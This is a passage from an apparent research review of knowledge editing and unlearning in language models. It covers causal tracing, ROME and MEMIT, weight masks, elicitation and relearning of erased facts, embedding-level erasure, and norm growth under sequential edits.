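| Tracing Reversal | 29.4 → 31.0% | 21.2 → 21.8% | 6.7 → 6.7% | 75.1 → 75.2% |
| Fact Erasure | 85.7 → 85.8% | 92.5 → 92.5% | 64.3 → 64.6% | 69.8 → 70.0% |
| Fact Amplification | 88.0 → 88.0% | 90.5 → 90.6% | 38.3 → 39.3% | 42.4 → 43.6% |
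| Fact Forcing | 42.2 → 42.5% | 34.5 → 35.4% | 69.7 → 72.4% | 63.4 → 66.6% |

Tracing helped most with Fact Forcing by fine-tuning, where it added only about three percentage points. It added almost nothing for Fact Erasure.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants to locate a fact in order to erase it, but it doesn't cover every kind of erasure. All four methods can write new values into the weights, so they can lower the probability of "Seattle" by adding something that works against it, whereas a mask can only delete. Masking may therefore depend more on where the fact is, which would be worth testing by repeating the experiment with masks restricted to one layer at a time.

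### How a layer can accept an edit to a fact it doesn't hold

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Information about the subject builds up gradually in the residual stream, and ROME seems able to outweigh what five or ten layers contribute by changing a single layer outside that range.

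They find this surprising, because later layers should depend on getting the right information at the right point. They cite a study of BERT as evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily badly damages the model. Meng and colleagues had cited the same study for nearly the opposite point, that changing the order of layers makes little difference, when they conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. If their conjecture is right, a successful edit at layer 18 can't show that the fact was stored there rather than at layer 15.

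A layer with two neurons shows how an override can work. Suppose the layer writes only a score for "Paris", with outgoing weights (1, 0). The Space Needle produces the activations (1, 2) and every other building produces (1, 0). All buildings get a Paris score of 1, so the layer's output contains no information about where any of them is. If we change the second weight from 0 to 0.5, the Space Needle's score rises to 2 and the others stay at 1. The edit is effective, carries over to any wording that produces the same activations, and leaves the scores of other buildings unchanged. It needed only a neuron that distinguishes the Space Needle from other buildings, and that neuron had no effect on the layer's output before the edit.

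Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that ROME can work in this way in real models. Each feed-forward output matrix in GPT-2 XL turns 6,400 activations into 1,600 numbers, so at least 4,800 of the 6,400 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. Activations can still differ between subjects along these dimensions, and an edit can connect such a difference to a direction that affects the output but normally varies little between the subjects. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

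They first demonstrated the effect without changing any weights. They took two facts with the same relation, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and searched a layer's activations for a single direction along which copying the Colosseum's value would make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The search often succeeded. But copying the layer's whole activation pattern had a negligible effect, so the layer as a whole did not determine which city the model named. The effect of the single direction also vanished when they removed the part of it that the output matrix maps to zero.

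They then approximated ROME's edits with a similar intervention along one direction, which closely matched the real edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the ignored part of the direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. They expect such directions to exist in almost any feed-forward layer that lies between two parts of the model that exchange the relevant information, whether or not the layer uses that information. In another task, where GPT-2 small has to pick the right name in a sentence, they found such a direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

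Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such directions illusions. They show that explanations most people would accept can also meet the definition, and they attribute the published examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026) discusses both positions.

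For editing, not much depends on the outcome. The objection concerns what a direction in the activations explains about the original model. An editor is allowed to open a new pathway, as Makelov and colleagues point out themselves. The mistake is to conclude from the edit's success that the layer already held the fact. (They checked their approximation only against the rewrite score and the overall size of the change, so it may not match ROME on related facts.)

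### Random attention heads work too

If an edit can work in many places, the obvious control is to edit elsewhere and see whether that works equally well. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) did this for truthfulness. They started with inference-time intervention, which makes a model answer more truthfully by adding a fixed vector to the outputs of 16 attention heads. The method chooses the heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones.

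The experiment used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. At first, the evidence for localization looked strong. Intervening on the 16 chosen heads worked far better than intervening on 16 random ones, which were drawn repeatedly and often had no noticeable effect.

This comparison has a weakness, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to work out what to add. Heads that don't separate true answers from false ones may simply get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore had an optimiser look for the best intervention on any given set of heads $S$ in a layer:

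$$r' = r + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h\, b_h$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream after the layer's normal contribution has been added, $o$ contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes. Training adjusts $a$, which sets how strong the intervention is on each input, and $b_h$, which sets what it adds. The training objective raises the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones.

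With this optimiser, training the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training the output matrices of all attention layers. But the same random heads that had seemed useless were often just as good as the chosen ones. Without this random control, one would probably take the first result as proof that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads, one at a time. Editing five of them individually worked as well as training the whole model, but none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. They conclude that a successful edit alone is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

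Location mattered somewhat, since the other 19 heads did worse. The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage in multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to rank given answers. But the edits were less local than "a single head" suggests, because the method restricts which heads can write, while $a$ still reads the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer.

More importantly, these experiments concern truthfulness and attention, not facts in feed-forward layers. Truthfulness is a general tendency that applies to every question, and it may be much easier to shift from many places in the model than a single fact, such as where a building is. The results do resemble those for neurons, though, where editing randomly chosen neurons failed with Dai and colleagues' fixed formula but worked with FiNE's optimiser. In both cases, location seemed decisive with a weak editing method and mattered much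 less with a strong one.

The survey *SoK* (2025) describes similar evidence for unlearning. In a controlled study, changing randomly selected regions of a model worked as well as changing the regions that supposedly held the knowledge.

### What tracing can still tell an editor

The best defense of causal tracing is that it measures which activations carry information about the answer while the model runs, and these need not be where an editor can best overwrite the answer. Hase and colleagues accept this and don't regard their results as a refutation of tracing. They also credit it with showing the importance of the last subject token, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens. This defense preserves tracing as a method, but it means giving up the inference from editing to storage, because a successful edit can't confirm what tracing found if the two experiments measure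 different things.

Another reply is that averages can guide the choice of layer even if tracing can't predict the best layer for each fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) partly supports this. It found that most facts have the same best layer, so choosing a single layer can work well for nearly all of them. But the paper also notes that existing selection methods have failed to find the best layer, and proposes a method based on gradients instead.

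Tests in other kinds of models give mixed evidence on whether tracing identifies the best places to edit. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), choosing layers by tracing instead of always editing the last three raised the three standard scores by less than half a point. It also raised a finer-grained generalization score from 70.9 to 75.0, but lowered the matching score for leaving other knowledge unchanged from 19.8 to 17.4.

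The best layer to edit can also depend on the test. Hase and colleagues found that edits to later layers were generally better at leaving the model's description of the subject as it was before, while edits to earlier layers mostly scored better on the other tests.

Tracing remains a standard first step in practice. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) describes it as the first of three stages in locating and editing a fact. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about where a fact is stored as one input in choosing which weights to change, an approach that seems more defensible to me.

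### Comparing a model before and after an edit

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, studied what a MEMIT edit changes inside Gemma-2 2B. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a tool that replaces a model's feed-forward layers with a large set of sparse features, to map which features contribute to an answer before and after the edit. They then compared the two maps.

After an edit moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, new features appeared at the last token of the subject in layers 7 to 10, where MEMIT writes. But features for the old answer disappeared mostly at the end of the prompt, in layers 15 to 25. One of these features responded to text about the Louvre in Paris. Two other edits, to the Taj Mahal's religion and the maker of the Pentium II, showed the same pattern.

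This is roughly what we would expect if the edit added something new early on and the model then stopped producing the old answer further along. It is less like replacing an entry in a table, where the new content should take the place of the old. But the disappearance of features at the end of the prompt doesn't show that the old fact was stored there either, because those features may have depended on information from the subject that no longer arrives.

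Some changes at the edited site weren't about the fact. Friedman and Song compared 25 edits and found two recurring features at the subject's position, in the layers that MEMIT edits. One appeared in 12 of the edits and the other in 5, although the facts were unrelated. Friedman and Song suspect that these features reflect the editing itself rather than the fact, and advise readers to discount them.

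The comparison has a serious limitation, which they acknowledge. Its features came from an existing transcoder for the original model and fit the edited model less well. A score for how much of the computation the features capture fell by about 0.3 on edited prompts but hardly changed on prompts about similar subjects. The comparison may therefore miss some of what happened at the edited site.

### Training new facts into chosen layers

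Teaching a model new facts avoids the question of where an old fact was stored. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught 25 synthetic facts to Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to the frozen model. They placed these matrices in the early, middle or late layers, or in all layers.

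| Layers trained | Questions about the facts answered correctly | Correct when the fact had to be applied in a new way |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 32.4% | 20.4% |
| Late | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| All | 89.6% | 82.0% |

The late layers did best of the three regions, and they also beat the early layers on the last column's measure in all four other models tested. Training all layers worked even better, but it made the model apply the facts more often where they didn't belong.

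This shows that location can matter a lot for how well a model learns a fact, and also that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored. ROME worked best in the middle layers, but LoRA worked best here in the late ones. If a successful edit showed where models store facts, these results would contradict each other. A simpler explanation is that the best layers to edit depend on the method. ROME changes one matrix at the subject's last token, while LoRA changes many matrices and affects every token. Ramnauth and Scassellati warn against reading their results as evidence of separate modules or knowledge stored in a unique location.

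### Neurons, matrices and masks

In all three approaches to editing, a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored, because different edits can also succeed. Changing a few neurons can replace an answer, but so can changing other neurons. ROME can replace an answer by changing a whole matrix, but it can do so in nearly any layer, so its success doesn't show that the fact was an association held by that matrix. A weight mask can suppress a group of facts, but masks trained from other random seeds also work, and they delete mostly different weights. Each success shows that an intervention of that size and shape is enough, but not that the model stored the fact in units of that size or that an editor has to use them.

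The LACUNA models provide the clearest counterexample. Boglioni and colleagues knew which weights had learned the personal details, and the best existing method suppressed e-mail addresses without singling out those weights, so inferring the location from that success would have been a mistake.

Boglioni and colleagues also explain why an attribution method can't supply the correct answers for such a test. If researchers use one method to define where the facts are, a second method's score only measures how closely the two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

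A useful control in ordinary models would be an equally well-optimised edit of the same size that has to avoid the supposed location. The usual comparison with random deletions or random neurons is too weak when researchers have optimised only the edit at that location. For masks, they could train a second mask that excludes every weight in the first. If such attempts kept failing, that would be some reason to think the first location was special.

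To support the claim that an intervention must work neuron by neuron, researchers would have to show that well-designed edits fail when they change only parts of neurons or spread the change over a whole matrix. Another successful neuron edit wouldn't support that claim, however few neurons it changed.

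## Do edits and erasures remove the old fact or hide it?

A successful edit doesn't show where the old fact was stored or what happened to it. ROME's update contains the term $v_* - Wk_*$, so it removes one layer's old output for the edited subject and puts a new value in its place. But ROME doesn't change the other 47 feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL. If some of them also helped to produce "Seattle", they still do, and the edited layer merely outweighs them.

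Whether such leftovers matter depends on the purpose. Someone who corrects an outdated fact in a chatbot may not care about them, but someone who removes hazardous material from a model that anyone can download certainly will. It helps to separate three standards, from the easiest to the hardest:

- Changed answer: the model stops giving the old answer to ordinary questions. Efficacy and generalization measure only this.
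- No elicitation: no rewording, change of format or added context brings the old answer back.
- No cheap relearning: a little further training doesn't bring it back either.

A model can learn any fact by training on it, so relearning a removed fact doesn't show that the fact was still stored. One way around this is to train the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others that don't follow from them. If it recovers those too, they must still have been stored.

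### One mask for thousands of edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues tested whether old answers survive ROME and MEMIT edits. They made 3,000 separate ROME edits, each to a fresh copy of the model, and trained a single weight mask on all of them. The training objective favoured the old answer over the new one, while limiting how many weights the mask could delete and how far the predictions could differ from the original model's. They tested the mask on 1,700 edits not used in training. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts in one batch, trained a mask on the last edited layer, and tested it on 1,000 other edits.

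| Method and model | Weights deleted in the layer (%) | Old answer preferred, training edits (%) | Old answer preferred, unseen edits (%) | Same top prediction as the original model, unseen edits (%) | Perplexity: original → edited → masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 83 | 82 | 77 | 17.8 → 44.5 → 25.7 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0 | 90 | 79 | 72 | 9.5 → 9.6 → 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 87 | 68 | 66 | 7.4 → 8.1 → 7.8 |
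| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 82 | 74 | 78 | 17.8 → 17.9 → 19.0 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8 | 87 | 78 | 65 | 9.5 → 10.8 → 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 88 | 70 | 60 | 7.4 → 7.7 → 7.7 |

Without the mask, the edited models rarely preferred the old answer (0.2% of the time for ROME in GPT-2 XL, and 7.2% at most). The ROME masks also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 for ten kinds of relation that were absent from training.

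This is strong evidence that the old facts are still there. A mask can only delete weights, and these 1,700 subjects never appeared in its training, so their answers have to come from the weights that remain.

"Old answer preferred" only compares two answers. In the tests by Meng and colleagues, the unedited GPT-2 XL ranked the false answer higher for 22.2% of CounterFact records, so if this sample is typical, 82% is about as good as the original model. Matching the original model's top prediction doesn't always show that the model has recalled the fact. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of only 4.5%, so its top prediction must often have been some other word.

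### Do edits work by overloading attention?

Holmov and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that ROME and MEMIT edits succeed because they make later attention layers respond too strongly. They measured how much each module adds to an answer's final score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added 4.55 to the new answer's score, 35 times the 0.13 it added to the old answer's score in the original model. Attention modules in later layers also added much more than usual, while later feed-forward layers changed little. With the mask in place, the spike at the edited layer disappeared and attention fell back towards normal. LLaMA-3.2 had only a small rise at the edited layer, followed by a sharp rise in attention at layers 19 to 21.

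To test whether this mechanism is necessary, they kept the mask in place while editing with ROME. The success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits "suppress rather than overwrite knowledge".

A more modest explanation is that the way ROME and MEMIT compute their updates gives most edits a shared side effect, which the mask happens to disable. The old fact would still survive under this explanation, but edits wouldn't work by overloading attention. Several things favour this explanation.

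Any successful ROME edit should make attention add more to the new answer, because attention has to carry the new value from the subject to the end of the prompt. Anything that cancels the edit will remove this extra contribution. The measurement also covers the output of the attention modules, not their attention weights. In LLaMA-3.2, the average probability of the new answer after a ROME edit was about 0.02%, so it is hard to say that the edit's signal dominates the output.

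The mask also mostly deletes weights that the edit barely changed. In GPT-2 XL, the size of the change was 18.47 over the whole matrix but 1.85 over the masked weights. If these figures are norms (square roots of summed squares), as the notation suggests, then the masked weights make up 10% of the layer but contain only about 1% of the edit's squared size:

$$\left(\frac{1.85}{18.47}\right)^2 \approx 0.01$$

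So the mask leaves nearly all of the edit in place. It must work mainly by removing original weights, which shifts the layer's output in a direction that counteracts something the edits have in common. A more direct method, deleting the 30% of weights that the edit had changed most, reversed over 90% of edits. Deleting whole blocks of weights, such as the most active neurons, had the same effect only when it removed 90% to 100% of the layer, so ROME's edits evidently aren't concentrated in a few neurons.

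The drop from 98% to 38% doesn't establish necessity either. More than a third of the edits still succeeded. The experiment compared the mask with no mask but didn't test a random mask of the same size, which would show how much of the drop comes from damaging the layer in general. It also restricted ROME to the masked layer, although Hase and colleagues found that ROME can edit facts in almost any layer.

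The oversized signal may come from an optimiser setting. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, point out that ROME, MEMIT and most of their successors search for the new value with a very high learning rate, 0.5, and then shrink the result if it gets too long. The vectors they end up with are still far longer than the model's normal ones. Lowering the rate to 0.01 brought them back to normal length, and the edit still met its objective equally well. (The MEMIT variant with this one change even beat MEMIT-LTI, a method with three extra constraints designed to stop edits from spilling over.)

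The most direct evidence comes from *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which measured attention itself while studying a side effect of edits. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, GPT-J tends to put the Pyramids in New York as well if the prompt has just mentioned the tower. Its answers to questions about the tower's other properties get even worse. The model preferred the right answer to such questions 79.7% of the time before a ROME edit and 11.9% afterwards. When particular attention heads had shifted more towards the last token of the edited subject, the wrong answer tended to be more probable, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.55 on the two tests.

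They then added a penalty that keeps the worst-affected heads close to their original behaviour during the search for the new value. In five models with 1.1 to 20 billion parameters, this improved the scores on the two tests by up to 295.8% and 130.9%, while edit success fell by only 0.19%. If edits needed over-attention to succeed, restraining it should have reduced edit success far more. The penalty covers only selected heads, so some milder over-attention might still be necessary, but for ROME it seems much more likely to me that over-attention is a side effect.

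MEMIT is a little harder to explain this way. Its edits barely raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, yet one mask reversed most of them, so what they share can't be general damage to the model. The case for a shared mechanism would be much stronger if a single mask trained on edits made with a low learning rate and restrained attention still reversed unseen edits.

### Prompts that bring the old answer back

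Recovering the old fact with a mask requires access to the weights and, for ROME, about 40 hours on a large GPU, but sometimes a prompt is enough. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when certain text comes before the question. They tried three kinds of text: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question containing it, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

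On the plain prompt, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all had an efficacy of 100% on LLaMA-3 8B. With the Wikipedia summary, the model went back to the old answer in 55.0% of cases after ROME edits, 52.8% after MEMIT and 72.5% after AlphaEdit. With the question, the rates were between 34% and 39%.

These rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary edits fail, because the researchers kept only test cases in which at least one of three editors (ROME, MEMIT or MEND) had already produced the old answer under such a prompt. This selection should have made ROME and MEMIT look worse than AlphaEdit. Yet AlphaEdit did much worse than both with the Wikipedia summary, and only slightly better with the question.

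All the added texts are also about the old answer, and most name it, so the model may simply be copying a name it has just read. Xie and colleagues traced the effect to certain attention heads in later layers, which write the old answer at the end of the prompt. Switching those heads off in the ROME-edited model lowered the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5% to 20.7%. This result would follow whether the heads copy from the prompt or retrieve a surviving fact. Putting a third, unrelated answer in the added text would help distinguish these explanations, because the model can only get that answer by copying.

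Either way, these edits change the model's answer but do not prevent prompts from eliciting the old one. They are also fragile in normal use, since conversations about a president often mention the previous one.

### Why related facts often stay the same

Changing one fact should change others. If an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the birthplace of Microsoft's founder should change too. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects, and most editors have handled them poorly. FiNE also did poorly when Pan and colleagues tested the logical consequences of its edits. Holmov and colleagues see these failures as a sign that the old fact is still in place and only suppressed.

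Whether an edit carries over to related questions is not a reliable sign of whether the old fact has been removed. A model could have learned the birthplace of Microsoft's founder as a separate association, in which case it would still give the old city even if every trace of the founder's name were gone. An edit can also carry over while the old fact survives.

Ye and colleagues found many cases where edits made by the classic methods carry over. Earlier tests mostly made the model complete a long sentence immediately. Ye and colleagues instead asked it the kind of question a user would ask in a chat, let it answer freely, and had another language model grade the answers from 0 to 100.

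| Model | No edit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.4 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

The results tended to be all or nothing. For ROME in Qwen3.5, 56.7% of answers got full marks and 24.2% got none. In 81.3% of the correct answers, the model wrote out the intermediate fact before reasoning from it. Once it has written "Steve Jobs", it can recall his birthplace, which the edit did not change. So a ripple effect mainly shows whether the model can reason in steps, and these results are compatible with the old fact still being in the weights.

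### Erasing a fact where the model looks it up

If old facts survive because editing methods change the wrong part of the model, changing a different part might remove them. Guo, Syed and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguish two steps in recall. Feed-forward layers early in the model look up the fact and add it to the subject's vector, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Damaging the extraction step changes the answer but leaves the fact in the subject's vector, where other components could still extract it.

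They worked with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,567 athletes in basketball, baseball and football. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, so they chose the feed-forward layers in that range. They compared this method with causal tracing and its faster approximation, attribution patching, which both choose components by their effect on the final answer. They then fine-tuned only the chosen components to make the model forget which athletes play basketball.

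| Components trained | Basketball players (%) | Other athletes (%) | Basketball players, multiple choice (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
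| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Attribution patching is a perfect example of a hidden fact. The model never gave the right sport in the original format but picked it from a list three times out of four. Training the lookup layers prevented this, although training the whole model did nearly as well. (With four sports to choose from, guessing would give 25%. A score of 11% suggests that the model had learned to avoid "basketball", which isn't quite the same as having lost the fact.)

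To test relearning, Guo and colleagues gave 16 or 64 athletes a false sport, retrained the model briefly on the true sports of half of them, and asked about the other half. After edits based on causal tracing, the model recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten answers, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. But training the whole model, or even random components, was competitive with editing the lookup layers. On CounterFact facts, the model regained at most 7% under any method, too little to distinguish the methods. The safest conclusion is that causal tracing is a poor way to choose where to erase facts. The advantage of the lookup layers over the whole model or random components is smaller and shows mainly in multiple-choice questions.

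Probes gave similar results. They could still recover the true sport from early layers almost perfectly after edits based on causal tracing, and they recovered it least well after edits to the lookup layers. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers.

They also trained weight masks that deleted about 6 million weights, to see which step each approach disrupts. A mask free to delete weights anywhere removed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads but only 0.10% of those in the lookup layers. With attribution patching, the figures were 0.60% and 0.12%. These results fit their explanation well. With causal tracing, however, the mask removed about the same share of weights from both steps, with 0.11% from the extraction heads, 0.15% from the extraction feed-forward layers and 0.13% from the lookup layers.

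### Silent outputs and leftover traces

Later studies have run similar tests on many more methods, with mostly discouraging results. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 unlearning methods on three datasets and found that the models could still answer paraphrased questions and kept the target facts in their intermediate layers.

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, tried to measure the gap between what a model outputs and what it retains about people and other named subjects after unlearning. They counted how often the model named the subject, and added up the probability it gave to words associated with that subject over the first ten tokens, whether or not it chose them. After unlearning with a method called ReGLU, Llama 3.1 8B named the subject in only 1.5% of its responses, but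 the associated words were 13 times as probable as before.

They then asked about the subjects indirectly, using aliases, descriptions, other languages or several turns of conversation. The untouched model revealed the subject in 63.9% of cases. Unlearning with ReGLU raised that rate to 72.1%, and two other methods, SimNPO and LUNAR, also raised it above the untouched model's. Their own method finds the direction in activation space that sets a subject apart from others, suppresses it, and trains the model to behave that way permanently. This lowered the rate to 20.2%.

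That is a large improvement, but one indirect question in five still worked, and Mahmood and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the deletion is irreversible. The method was also less reliable in other models. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, it nearly stopped the model from producing the name but made the associated words 11 times as probable. In the 14-billion-parameter version, it cut the probability of those words to less than a twentieth of its original value.

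### Knowledge left in the token embeddings

Almost all the methods so far edit feed-forward layers. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that this overlooks the vectors the model assigns to tokens before the first layer. For example, the vector for "Hogwarts" may already contain a lot of information about Harry Potter.

Their method, EMBER, writes each token's vector $e_t$ as a sum of shared directions $z_i$ with strengths $Y_{i,t}$, most of which are zero. It picks out the set $F$ of directions that belong to the concept and subtracts them:

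$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

With $\delta = 1$, this removes exactly the part that the decomposition found. Larger values remove more and often worked better. For each concept, EMBER changes at most 174 tokens, or 0.14% of the vocabulary.

Suslik and colleagues combined it with existing methods, including RMU and CRISP, and tested the combinations on 18 concepts. CRISP fine-tunes a model to suppress autoencoder features. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased concept, before and after fine-tuning on a few paragraphs about it. Unedited, Gemma scored 73.3% and Llama 84.4%. Guessing would give 25%.

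| Model | Method | After erasure | After relearning | After erasure, with EMBER | After relearning, with EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | RMU | 43.4 | 56 | 29.9 | 47 |
| | CRISP | 32.9 | 55 | 29.2 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 22.2 | 47 |
| | CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 26.9 | 52 |

The results for RMU in Llama show why relearning needs a separate test. After erasure, the model scored about as well as guessing, but retraining on a few paragraphs restored most of its original score. Adding EMBER did not change the score after erasure but lowered the score after relearning by 23 points. The best combination, EMBER with a method that removes similar directions from the feed-forward layers, scored only 35% after relearning. Random noise on the same tokens had much less effect than EMBER, so the direction of the change matters.

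It is less clear that EMBER removes facts rather than blocking access to them. When the researchers asked an edited Gemma who the main character in Harry Potter is, it asked for context, as if it didn't recognise the name. A model that no longer recognises a name can't retrieve facts about the person, even if its later layers still hold them. The researchers expect the same concept to remain accessible through tokens in other languages. Gemma uses one matrix for both reading and predicting tokens, but they edited only the copy used for reading, and they note that someone could copy the intact one back. That would undo EMBER's part of the erasure without any training.

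They left PISCES out of their main comparison because it did badly on multiple-choice questions, which they attribute to its focus on suppressing output in free text. So its good resistance to relearning in earlier tests doesn't show whether the fact can still be elicited in another format.

### Fine-tuning after deleting weights or neurons

Of the experiments covered here, only the one by Bayazit and colleagues compares neurons with single weights after further training. They took 363 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question, and collected the ConceptNet facts that the questions rely on. They trained a weight mask and a neuron mask to remove those facts from GPT-2 small, then fine-tuned each masked model on the benchmark's ordinary training questions in three ways: head tuning (which trains only the output part), LoRA, and full fine-tuning. The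 last three columns give the change in percentage points relative to the unmasked model.

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy without a mask (%) | Random mask | Neuron mask | Weight mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | 37.19 | −3.21 | −6.61 | −14.42 |
| LoRA | 48.67 | −1.75 | +1.28 | −3.95 |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.79 | +2.39 | +1.47 | −3.60 |

After head tuning, the model with the weight mask scored 22.8%, barely above guessing. The other two kinds of fine-tuning closed most of the gap. A remaining difference of 3.95 points is only about 14 of the 363 questions, and the random mask accounts for some of it. The model with the neuron mask scored lower than the unmasked model only after head tuning, and slightly higher after the other two kinds.

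Neuron masks had suppressed other ConceptNet facts far more strongly than weight masks in the same model, raising perplexity by 22,422, compared with 636 for weight masks. Yet fine-tuning undid the neuron-mask deletion more completely. This counts against the idea that only removing whole neurons permanently removes a fact.

The experiment is a mild test of relearning, however, because the training questions weren't about the erased facts. It also used one small model whose accuracy never reached 50%. Retraining on half of the erased facts and asking about the rest, as Guo and colleagues did with athletes, would be a harder test of both kinds of mask, and the weight mask's small advantage might disappear.

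## Does finer targeting protect the model over many edits?

Most of the experiments so far began each edit from a fresh copy of the model. In practice, someone who corrects a second fact edits a matrix that already contains the first change. Researchers call this sequential or lifelong editing, and with the standard methods it eventually ruins the model. Supporters of neuron-level editing blame the damage on updates that change whole matrices, and expect it to stop if an editor changes only the relevant neurons.

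### Why repeated edits damage a model

Suppose edit $n$ has the key $k_n$ and replaces the old value $v_n^{old} = W_{n-1}k_n$ with $v_n^{new}$. Setting $C = I$ to keep the algebra short, ROME's formula becomes

$$W_n = W_{n-1} + \frac{(v_n^{new} - v_n^{old})\,k_n^T}{\lVert k_n\rVert^2}$$

Immediately after edit $m$, the matrix gives exactly the right value for $k_m$. Every later edit whose key overlaps with $k_m$ then shifts that value a little, so after $T$ edits

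$$W_T k_m = v_m^{new} + \sum_{n=m+1}^{T} \frac{k_n \cdot k_m}{\lVert k_n\rVert^2}\,(v_n^{new} - v_n^{old})$$

If each overlap factor is 0.05, one later edit adds only 5% of its own correction, which is probably harmless. After 1,000 later edits, the errors add up to about 1.6 times a typical correction if they point in random directions, and to 50 times if they all point the same way. Errors build up in the same way for unedited facts.

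The matrix also grows. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues expand the squared norm of $W_n$ (the sum of its squared weights) and find that most terms cancel:

$$\lVert W_n\rVert^2 = \lVert W_{n-1}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert v_n^{new}\rVert^2 - \lVert v_n^{old}\rVert^2}{\lVert k_n\rVert^2}$$

An edit enlarges the matrix whenever the new value is longer than the old one. A larger matrix produces longer old values, and because the optimiser builds each new value by adding a correction to the old one, the new values get longer too. In their measurements, the squared lengths of both rose roughly in line with $\lVert W\rVert^2$, but those of the new values rose faster. Each edit then multiplies the squared norm by a factor slightly above 1, so it grows exponentially. At 0.5% per edit, 1,000 edits would multiply it by almost 150. This would explain why a model can seem fine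 for hundreds of edits and then fail quickly.

During sequential MEMIT editing of Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, the norm grew almost exponentially, and edit success fell as it rose. An experiment that varied the order of edits makes it more plausible that large values cause the failure. Liu, Zhu and colleagues ranked 4,000 CounterFact edits by the size of the change MEMIT would make for each one in the original model. After 1,500 edits, AlphaEdit's overall score was 81.8 in the normal order but 54.7 when the largest edits came first.

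The next table shows when each editor collapsed, meaning the first checkpoint at which its overall CounterFact score was 60 or lower. Each step changed one fact. RECT and PRUNE are variants that restrict the weight change, and "anchored" is the remedy that Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose.

| Editor | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, anchored | GPT-J | GPT-J, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
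| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
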